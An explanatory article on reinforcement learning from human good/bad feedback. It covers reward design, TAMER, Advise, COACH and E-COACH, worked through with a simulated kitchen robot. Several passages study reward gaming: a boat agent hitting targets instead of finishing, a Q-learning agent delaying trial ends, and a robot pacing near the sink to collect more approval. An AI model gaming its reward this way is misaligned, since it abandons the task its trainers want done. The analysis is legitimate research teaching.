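# Specifying hierarchical and complex reward functions from human judgements of actions

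## Rewards, subtasks and judgements of single actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the rule that determines the reward. Since at least 2001, some researchers have instead let a person, called the trainer, supply the reward by watching the agent and marking what it does as good or bad. These marks are called evaluative feedback. The method suits simple behaviour but works less well when the trainer wants behaviour with several parts, such as subtasks in a certain order, rules about how to carry out each subtask, or several objectives of unequal importance.

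Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, trained a simulated robot in iTHOR, a simulator of household rooms. Two apples and two eggs lie on a kitchen table with a stool beside it, and the robot has to carry the items one at a time to a sink on the other side of the room. The person in charge also wants the robot to alternate between apples and eggs (of the six possible orders of the two kinds, only two alternate) and to keep away from the stool while carrying an egg. This slightly simplifies the experiment, in which the stool rule also covered the walk to fetch an egg and the researchers stated both rules in English instead of pressing "good" or "bad".

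### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, which contains everything its decision may depend on. The kitchen robot's state consists of thirty numbers that give the robot's position and heading, the positions of the stool, the sink and the four items, and whether each item is on the table, in the robot's grip or in the sink. The agent then takes an action $a$. The robot has five actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up the nearest item, and put down the held item. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, if the robot turns left three times in four when the stool is ahead, then $\pi(\text{left} \mid s) = 0.75$ in those states.

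A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The basic reward function in the kitchen experiment gives 10 points for each item that reaches the sink and subtracts 0.1 for every step. Researchers call it a flat reward, or a Markov reward, because it depends only on the current state and action.

The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with distant ones usually counting for less:

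$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how quickly the weights on later rewards shrink. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10-point delivery after thirty other steps adds $10 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 7.4 points, to the return; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it adds about 0.4. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the learning is myopic.

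The reward for one action is a poor guide to how good the action is. A step towards the sink costs 0.1 and earns nothing until the delivery. The action value fills this gap: it is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, write it as

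$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a] = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_\pi(s')$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $v_\pi(s')$, the state value, is the return to expect from $s'$ onwards. The advantage is the difference between the two kinds of value:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Suppose a robot has a stool ahead of it and the reward function penalises closeness to the stool. Turning left has an action value of 8, and going forward has an action value of 4. If the policy turns left three times in four and otherwise goes forward, the state value is $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 = 7$. Turning left then has an advantage of 1, and going forward has an advantage of −3. If the policy changed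 to always turn left, the advantage of turning left would drop to 0, although the action would be no worse than before.

### The objective and the reward

All of these quantities start from a reward function, which may not match the task objective. The task objective is what the person wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this distinction in their reward design problem, which Qian and colleagues build on. A fitness function scores the agent's finished policy, and the designer searches for the reward function that produces the highest-scoring policy when the agent is trained on it. The designer can't read the fitness function directly and can only submit a policy and see its score.

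In the kitchen task, four deliveries earn 40 points minus a penalty for the steps, regardless of the order of the items or how near the eggs pass to the stool. The researchers ran the training five times with this task reward and a bonus for completing subtasks. They left out the two extra wishes, which were to alternate the items and keep the eggs away from the stool. The robots cleared the table well enough. Subtracting the scores for the two wishes from the reported total leaves about 31.6 points, which fits four deliveries in roughly 84 steps. But they averaged only 4.1 of a possible 15 points for alternation, and lost 23.4 points for coming within 1.5 metres of the stool on egg trips, at one point per step. None of the five runs fully satisfied either wish, because the reward had no term for the order of the items or for the stool, rather than because the learning had failed.

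### Why people judge instead of writing rewards

Here, someone could add the missing terms by hand, and the researchers did so in a preliminary experiment, but specifying a reward is often much harder. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) explain that writing a reward is trivial in a toy grid world, where −1 per step and +1 at the goal is enough. In a complicated environment, the designer has to foresee every obstacle the agent might meet and settle the trade-offs between goals in advance, so in practice designers repeatedly check and revise the reward. A reward that misses a trade-off can lead to seriously wrong behaviour. In their example, an agent steering a boat in a race learned to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because hitting the targets earned the highest score.

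Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, saying that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. One of their running examples is a household robot that arrives in a new home after general training elsewhere. It still has to learn where its owners keep their things and which behaviours they want it to avoid. The owners probably couldn't list all of this in advance, but they would soon notice when the robot got it wrong.

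The other standard method is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the agent imitates them. The person may lack the skill to do this, and demonstrating becomes awkward when the robot's body is very different from a human one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback. The trainer's own ability at the task therefore need not limit the agent's. The survey cites Warnell and colleagues (2018), whose agents learned an Atari bowling game from human feedback and came to play better than their trainers. One result in one game can't show that this holds generally, and the survey adds that the trainer's skill at judging may still limit what the agent learns.

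Evaluative feedback is useful because people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to produce or define it. The signal is simple. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Pilarski and colleagues (2011) converted approval to +0.5, disapproval to −0.5 and silence to 0. Most trainers give feedback by pressing a button, though researchers have also tried to infer it from gestures, facial expressions and brain waves.

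### What the different kinds of input convey

People can also communicate what they want through demonstrations and instructions, which differ in how much information a single signal conveys. In the kitchen example, a person could give a demonstration by steering the robot to the sink by hand, which supplies a correct action for every state along the route. An instruction could state the alternation rule, which is very efficient if the person can put the rule into words and the agent (or whoever programs it) can turn those words into behaviour. Other instructions name only the next goal, such as "fetch an egg", and leave the movements to the robot.

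Comparisons require less from the trainer, who only has to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose method Zhang and colleagues summarise, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and fitted a reward function to their choices. The number of human judgements could be as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent took. However, a comparison does not show which moment in a clip determined the choice, and watching two clips may take more time and attention than scoring one action.

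With evaluative feedback, the agent chooses the actions and the trainer only scores them. When the trainer says "bad", the agent learns that one action was wrong but not which action would have been better. If the robot goes forward and the trainer objects, it has to try the other four actions to find out which the trainer would have approved. A "good" gives the agent more information about what to do, but doesn't explain why the trainer approved.

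### Subtasks, and two meanings of "hierarchical"

Nobody would describe the kitchen task as 84 separate movements. It falls into fetching and delivering, and hierarchical reinforcement learning builds such pieces into the agent, much as a programmer divides a program into subroutines. The usual formalism is the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). A subtask, or option, is a stretch of behaviour that the agent chooses as a unit. In the notation of Klissarov and colleagues it is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

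- $\mathcal{I}$ marks the states in which the option may start. "Fetch an egg" may start when the grip is empty and an egg lies on the table.
- $\pi(a \mid s, o)$ is the option's own policy, which picks the movements while option $o$ is running. Here it takes the robot to an egg and closes the grip.
- $\beta(s, o)$ is the probability that the option stops in state $s$. For "fetch an egg" it is 1 once the egg is in the grip and 0 before that.

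A separate high-level policy chooses which option to run next. The kitchen robot has four options (fetch an apple, fetch an egg, deliver an apple, deliver an egg), each lasting up to about thirty steps, and eight choices clear the table. If the agent lets each option run to its end, the reward for choosing option $o$ in state $s$ is what accumulates along the way:

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_{t+\tau} \;\big|\; o \text{ starts in } s \text{ at time } t\big]$$

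with $\tau$ the number of steps until the option stops. Fetching an egg in thirty steps therefore earns −3 points under the task reward if $\gamma = 1$, and delivering it in another thirty earns 7.

Designers can also write a separate reward for each level. A high-level reward scores which subtask the agent picks, and a low-level reward scores how it carries the subtask out. Qian and colleagues call the search for such a pair hierarchical reward design. In the kitchen task, alternation belongs to the high level and the stool to the low level.

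Subtasks that are poorly matched to the task can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which spares an agent from learning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

So far "hierarchical" has meant that longer stretches of behaviour contain shorter ones. Some researchers also use the word for objectives that differ in importance, and a task can be hierarchical in either sense without the other. A single subtask, such as getting an egg past a stool, can involve a trade-off between safety and speed, and a long task can have many nested subtasks that are equally important.

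The kitchen task is hierarchical in both senses. Qian and colleagues had a language model write the reward code and told it to weight alternation much more than the step penalties but less than a delivery. In their own hand-written measure, each correct alternation earns 5 points and a delivery earns 10. A thirty-step walk loses 3, so the robot still gains if it has to make an extra trip across the room to alternate. They found that getting the robot to alternate at all was highly sensitive to the scale of the reward, so turning even a simple ranking into numbers can take some care.

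### A trainer with two buttons

A trainer could watch this robot and press one of two buttons, "good" or "bad", after every move. A run of 84 steps would then give 84 binary judgements.

A robot puts the first apple in the sink, drives back to the table and picks up the second apple, and the trainer presses "bad". The movement was fine and the apple does have to reach the sink at some point, but the robot's last delivery was also an apple. If it had been an egg, the same pick-up would have deserved a "good". The trainer therefore has to convey how this pick-up relates to a delivery perhaps thirty steps earlier. Only the second, third and fourth pick-ups of a run clearly show the rule. A trainer could also judge the robot's movements leading up to these pick-ups, but would have to guess which item it is heading for.

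The stool requires different feedback from the trainer. Driving past it is bad when the robot is holding an egg but harmless when it is holding an apple, so the trainer has to mark the same movement both ways, often enough for the pattern to show. The experiment set the limit for driving too close at 1.5 metres, which someone with two buttons can only convey through examples on either side of it. A proper detour also leads away from the sink for a few steps before it leads back. A trainer focused on progress towards the sink might press "bad" at exactly the steps that another, thinking of the egg, would approve.

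The relative weight of the two wishes may be hardest to convey, since there is no button for "very bad". Picking up the wrong kind of item and brushing against the stool each get one "bad", so the learner cannot tell from these two presses which mistake the trainer would rather tolerate. Timing adds ambiguity because, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note, a person always reacts a little after the event, and the reaction may concern one state or the whole sequence of states that led up to it.

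Learning a reward function from judgements of single actions presents four separate difficulties. First, "good" can rate the action itself, the consequences the trainer expects, or how the action compares with the agent's usual behaviour, and two well-known learning algorithms, TAMER and COACH, are based on different interpretations. Second, an agent that adds up judgements over time may score higher by repeating approved actions than by finishing the task. Third, some preferences, including certain preferences about order, cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Fourth, a judgement of a single action may refer to the choice of subtask or to how the agent is carrying it out.

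## What a trainer means by calling an action good or bad

The kitchen robot is carrying an egg to the sink with the stool ahead of it. It turns left, and the trainer presses "good". The robot's learning algorithm has to turn that press into a number, and researchers have given at least four accounts of what the number measures:

- a reward, like the 10 points for a delivery, which the robot should collect as much of as possible over time;
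- a forecast of how well things will go if the robot turns left now and then behaves as the trainer would like;
- a comparison with the robot's habits, so that "good" means better than what the robot usually does in this spot;
- a label for the correct action, from a trainer who sometimes presses the wrong button.

The choice matters most once the robot has learned something. Suppose it now turns left every time and the trainer has stopped marking its actions. If the marks were rewards, the robot no longer receives any reward and has a reason to try something else. If they were comparisons, a robot that already behaves well should expect no marks. If they were labels, the robot has no new evidence and can keep relying on the old marks.

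### Marks as rewards

A programmer who takes the marks for rewards can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In Q-learning, for instance, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action. After it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the mark $f$ and arrives in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

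The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the mark plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference the agent closes in each update. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate.

Pilarski and colleagues also used the marks as rewards, with a different algorithm, to train the controller of a prosthetic arm. According to Zhang and colleagues, the controller learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the trainer must also avoid loopholes in the marks, such as a loop of approved actions that the agent can repeat to collect reward.

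### TAMER: predicting the next mark

An attentive trainer can look ahead on the agent's behalf. Someone who sees the robot turn away from the stool knows where that turn leads and can approve it within a second or so. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, concluded that the agent only needs to learn which actions the trainer rates highly. They called their framework TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

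A TAMER agent fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's mark. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the state and action. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It adds up the marks that have arrived since the last time step. Call the total $h$.
2. If $h$ is not zero, it compares $h$ with the prediction for the action it has just taken and shifts the weights to shrink the error: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot \phi)\,\phi$.
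3. It observes the new state, predicts the mark for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The agent needs no separate rule for trying other actions. If the robot keeps driving at the stool, each "bad" lowers the prediction for going forward until another action has the highest prediction. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but they add that it isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know about some of the actions or can't judge them.

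In fast tasks, several actions may go by before the trainer can press a key. Knox and Stone therefore choose a probability distribution over reaction times and give each recent action a share of the mark equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. In Mountain Car, one of their test tasks, a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each. The agent then corrects its model using the features of these actions, weighted by their shares.

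In the other task, nine people used two keys to teach agents to play the puzzle game Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Some methods that learned without a trainer ended up far better (one reached 586,103 lines), but they needed thousands of games. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further.

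Researchers disagree about what the model $\hat H$ has learned. Knox and Stone call it the trainer's reinforcement function, a reward-like quantity that the agent maximises only one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues call it value-like, reading a mark as a rough estimate of the action value $q_{\pi_H}(s,a)$ under $\pi_H$, the policy the trainer has in mind. The agent behaves the same under both readings because it uses a discount factor of 0, which makes an action's value equal to its immediate reward. The difference matters only when someone raises the discount factor. If the marks already included future reward, the agent would then count that reward twice, once in the trainer's mark and again in its own sum.

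### Advise: marks as fallible labels

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a press as evidence about which action is correct. Their algorithm, Advise, has one main setting, the probability $C$ that a mark agrees with the correct answer. Take $C = 0.8$ and start with even odds that turning left is correct. Each "right" multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Only the difference $\Delta$ between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" marks matters, and the probability that the action is correct comes to

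$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With two more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, the formula gives $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)$, or about 0.94. The result is the same for seven "right" marks and five "wrong" ones as for two "right" marks and no "wrong" ones. If the trainer chooses marks at random, $C$ is 0.5 and the formula always gives 0.5.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has just one correct action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. The weight of action $a$ is then $C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$. For the kitchen robot, with two net "right" marks on turning left and none on the other four actions, left gets a weight of 0.64 and the others get 0.04 each. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives left a probability of 80%. This is lower than 94% because left started with a one-in-five chance of being correct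 instead of one in two.

An Advise agent also learns from an ordinary task reward, which gives it a second set of probabilities for the actions. It multiplies the two sets and rescales the result. In tests with a simulated teacher who marked every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in a small Pac-Man game and 0.45 in a version of Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the same learner without a teacher. An agent that added the marks to its task reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher marked less often or less reliably, Advise scored near or above 0, while each of the other methods scored below 0 in at least one case. However, the researchers gave Advise the true value of $C$ and tuned the other methods only for the perfect teacher.

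A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that counting labels amounts to converting them into values. Zhang and colleagues also list Advise among the methods that treat feedback as reward. Although the count is a number, it measures evidence about one action in one state. The agent never adds up counts from successive steps, so it gains nothing by repeating an approved action. The count doesn't measure importance either. If the trainer presses "right" ten times for steering around the stool and once for picking up an egg, the robot becomes surer about the steering, but the presses don't show which of the two matters more.

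Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 people. Each person watched videos of Pac-Man games and marked the moves, and the researchers trained agents with each person's marks, setting $C$ to 0.7. The agents averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another over 1,000 games, compared with 444 and 372 for agents trained with marks from a simulated teacher. The simulated teacher had a single winning strategy and marked as wrong any move that departed from it, whereas people may approve of several good strategies. When a person marks an action as correct, they apparently don't always mean that every other action was wrong.

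The formula also treats each mark as independent evidence, although Cederborg and colleagues concede that someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. If a trainer wrongly believes that one metre is a safe distance from the stool, twenty presses will repeat the same error, and the formula will assign near certainty to the wrong conclusion.

### COACH: marks as comparisons with the agent's habits

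Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by recruiting people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock, through "do nothing" at 0, to praise and treats.

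Each group watched a dog make three scripted trips. On the first two, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. On the third trip, the dog took the roundabout route for every group. The researchers compared the groups' marks for the first step of that trip.

| What the dog did on its first two trips | Mean mark for the same step on the third |
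|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

So people tended to reward the step in a dog that had previously done worse and punish it in the other dogs. Earlier studies had found that trainers praise less as an agent learns. The trainers' tiredness could explain that, but it can't easily explain a change from praise to punishment.

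The advantage behaves similarly. A safe detour has a positive advantage for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and a negative one for a dog that usually takes the best route. But the marks only loosely match the advantage. For a dog that has always taken the detour, the advantage is 0, which is between the other two, yet trainers gave this dog the lowest average mark of the three (the difference from the dog that got worse was not statistically significant). Perhaps trainers compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the best route. The study is good evidence that marks depend on what the agent did before, and weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

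This dependence makes it harder to learn several wishes at once. The size of a mark may reflect how much the robot still has to improve rather than how much the trainer cares. A trainer who stops praising detours around the stool because the robot has mastered them still wants the egg kept safe.

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage reading. It belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly. Such methods normally estimate the advantage of an action from rewards. In COACH the trainer's mark $f$ takes its place:

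$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. A "good" moves them in that direction, a "bad" moves them in the opposite direction, and if the trainer says nothing, they stay the same. The policy that the researchers used in simulation gives each action a preference score, and feedback on an action changes its score by an amount proportional to $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$. A "good" therefore raises the score three times as much for an action that the robot takes a quarter of the time as for one that it takes three-quarters of the time.

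For live training, the agent applies each mark to the action it took a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients in which each older one shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ per step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

A mark can then strengthen or weaken the actions that led up to the one the trainer was judging.

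One of the co-authors used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER the robot learned three of them, failed at the two that the trainer had built up from parts, and tended to forget earlier lessons. The researchers traced the forgetting to TAMER's regression. Suppose a burst of presses has taught the model to predict a mark of 5 for staying put and 3 for moving forward. A single "good" worth 1 for staying is then 4 below the prediction, so the model lowers its estimate, perhaps to below 3, and the robot moves forward. They produced this effect on the real robot, which drove forward when praised for staying. In COACH any positive mark makes the marked action more likely.

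Both algorithms have versions for agents that see only images. Warnell and colleagues trained their bowling agent with *Deep TAMER* (2017), which fits TAMER's model with a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network for COACH's policy. This version, Deep COACH, compresses the images with a network trained beforehand on 10,000 pictures, and it replays past marks together with up to ten steps of the behaviour that preceded each one. It also keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few marks can change which action is most likely.

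Two of the paper's authors trained Deep COACH agents on two tasks in the game Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred marks. Deep TAMER agents also learned to reach the block, but they needed many marks before their behaviour changed, and in some patrol runs they forgot what they had learned and never recovered. The trainers gave fewer marks as the Deep COACH agents improved, as the advantage reading predicts. But these trainers knew the theory, so their habits are weak evidence of how other people train.

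### When the trainer and the algorithm disagree

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested what happens when an algorithm misinterprets its trainer's feedback. In a simulated grid, the agent started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same edge, where it earned 5 points. The direct path crossed six cells that each deducted a point. A program acted as the trainer and gave task, action or improvement feedback. Task feedback consisted only of these points. Action feedback added +1 for each action that matched an optimal policy. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each action over the agent's current policy. The researchers ran every combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times.

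| | Task feedback | Action feedback | Improvement feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned well | Did badly, putting off the end of the trial to collect more approval | Floundered for a long time; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 trials |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Did slightly better than COACH | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never reached the goal in 100 trials |
| COACH | Did badly without a trace; learned reasonably with one, but more slowly than Q-learning | Learned well | Did best |

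Each algorithm did best with the type of feedback it was designed for. The experiment therefore shows how much worse an algorithm does with other types, but it can't show which type people actually give. COACH adapted best of the three when it had an eligibility trace. The simulated trainer also had an advantage over a human one because it could calculate the agent's policy exactly, while a person has to infer the policy by watching the agent.

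Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH has no discount factor, so it learns as if later rewards counted in full. In their example, going left yields 4 points and then 10 more, while going right yields 10 points and then nothing. If the task's discount factor is $\gamma$, going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, which is more than 10 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the agent should go right, but COACH will learn to go left.

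They conclude that COACH can settle on a poor policy when the feedback is the one-step reward, or when it is 1 for an action that matches the trainer's policy and 0 otherwise. In the abstract they say this can also happen with advantage feedback, but in the body of the paper they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH converges in that case.

Their remedy is E-COACH, or episodic COACH. The trace no longer fades, and the agent multiplies each mark by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began:

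$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t f e$$

Each action is now credited with the discounted sum of the marks from that action to the end of the episode. If the marks are rewards, this sum estimates the action value, which a policy-gradient method needs. If the marks are advantages, the later ones average to zero. For the robot that turns left three times in four, with advantages of 1 for left and −3 for forward, the average is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-3) = 0$. The sum therefore equals the action's own advantage on average, and the update again points in the right direction.

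Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under both of these schemes, at least to a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot that isn't a maximum). Their proof for marks of 1 and 0 seems less secure. An agent that always matches the trainer's policy collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and they argue that any departure loses one of these terms. This holds if the marks continue forever, but in a task that ends at the goal, the agent may collect more by postponing the end, as Q-learning did under action feedback. The proofs also assume a perfectly consistent trainer, and the experiments used no human trainers. Q-learning worked under all three schemes in Shah and colleagues' simulated grid, but not in the earlier test, so results from one such small world may not hold in another.

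### Silence and the trainer's style

None of these algorithms learns much from a trainer who does nothing. Knox and Stone skip the update when no mark arrives, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result. In COACH a mark of 0 changes nothing, which makes sense if 0 means that the agent did about as well as usual. Advise counts only explicit labels. But the people in Cederborg and colleagues' study were silent about 30% of the time, and their silence may have carried information.

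The meaning of a trainer's feedback depends on the trainer. Zhang and colleagues cite Loftin and colleagues (2016), who found that some people mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish mistakes or hardly respond at all. Experience training pets can affect a person's style, and so can the way the agent responds. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and stays silent after 90% of mistakes. If an action has a 50% chance of being correct, silence lowers that probability to $0.2/(0.2+0.9)$, or about 18%. If the trainer instead punishes 80% of mistakes and stays silent after 90% of correct actions, silence raises it to about 82%.

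The SABL algorithm (Loftin and colleagues, 2015) uses this. Like Advise, it treats marks as evidence about the correct policy, but it also has parameters for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues note that SABL can learn these parameters during training.

Instructions can also change what silence means. After a first round without guidance about silence, Cederborg and colleagues told half of their trainers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that he would take it as disapproval. Marks from the first round had produced average scores of 462 and 413 on the two boards. The scores fell to 447 and 371 when trainers believed that silence meant approval, but hardly changed, at 459 and 410, when they believed that it meant disapproval. The researchers had asked the approval group to press "correct" only when they were sure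 that a move was the best one, which may have left the agent with fewer useful positive marks.

### Inferring what kind of feedback it is

 

An agent could try to infer from its trainer's marks how the trainer uses them. SABL does this for the frequency of praise and punishment, and Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that future methods might infer the type of feedback and adapt to it during training. Some recent work instead combines several types that the researchers have already told apart. In preliminary trials for *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers fitted reward models to five types of synthetic feedback, including evaluative marks, comparisons and demonstrations, and used them to train a simulated running robot. *MAVRL* (2026) infers a single underlying reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Each type has its own probability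 model, so nobody has to weight the types by hand, and the combined estimates did better than estimates from any one type. Even when a signal is known to be a rating, the model still has to link each number to the underlying reward, and that link depends on whether a high rating means a good action, good prospects or an improvement on the agent's habits.

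## Why adding up a trainer's approval can teach the wrong behaviour

An algorithm that treats a trainer's feedback as reward searches for the behaviour with the largest total reward, which may not be what the trainer wanted. For example, MacGlashan and colleagues' Q-learning agent delayed the end of its trials to collect more approval.

A robot is three steps from the sink with the last egg, and the task ends when it arrives. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the sink and −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight there earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$. Stepping forward and back forever earns

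$$1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma^2 - 0.5\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1 - 0.5\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

| | Return at $\gamma = 0.5$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the sink | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| Step forward and back forever | 1.00 | 2.89 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gets a higher discounted total by never reaching the sink. The total is higher still, at about 3.61, if it walks to within one step of the sink and paces back and forth there. From that spot, the last step scores 1 but ends the marks, while turning back scores −0.5 and leads to more praise. With these marks, turning back gives a higher total than finishing whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.82.

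The trainer could give a larger reward for the last step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ anything above 2.1 is enough, but at 0.99 it takes about 25, and at 1 no finite reward is enough, because the total from pacing grows without limit. Punishing the step back harder also works. With a penalty of a full point, pacing is worth only 0.53 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot goes to the sink. But the trainer has to know to balance the marks this way, and has to do so on every loop the robot might find.

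*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls such a loop a positive circuit because the robot can repeat it and the trainer's rewards along it add up to more than zero.

### Potential-based shaping

Programmers had already met these loops when they added hints to a hand-written task reward, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards its goal and took nothing away for heading in the other direction, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) then worked out a form of hint that can't do this. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state is, with 0 at the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ earns, on top of the task reward,

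$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the agent adds these hints up over $n$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is minus the number of steps to the sink, a robot three steps away starts at −3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three steps to the sink earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1, for a discounted total of $1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3$. Stepping back from two steps away to three earns −0.7, so pacing back and forth forever also earns a discounted total of $(1.2 - 0.63)/0.19 = 3$. Both plans earn the same from the hints, so the better plan depends on the task reward. A penalty of 0.1 per step, as in the kitchen experiment, is enough to make the robot go to the sink.

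A trainer's marks don't meet this condition. At $\gamma = 1$, the penalty for a step back would have to equal the reward for the step forward, but the trainer in the example gives a penalty only half that size. People would find it hard to keep rewards and penalties balanced in this way, especially since their marks depend on what the agent did before. A more basic problem is that shaping assumes a separate task reward that already defines the objective. If the marks are the only reward and they satisfy the condition, every policy has the same return and the agent has no basis for preferring one, so marks can teach the task by themselves only if they violate the condition.

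### How often trainers create loops

Loops matter mainly because most people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone cite Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), who had 18 people train an agent. In the first quarter of the session, when the agents were generally at their worst, 16 of the 18 gave more positive feedback than negative. Knox and Stone also examined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

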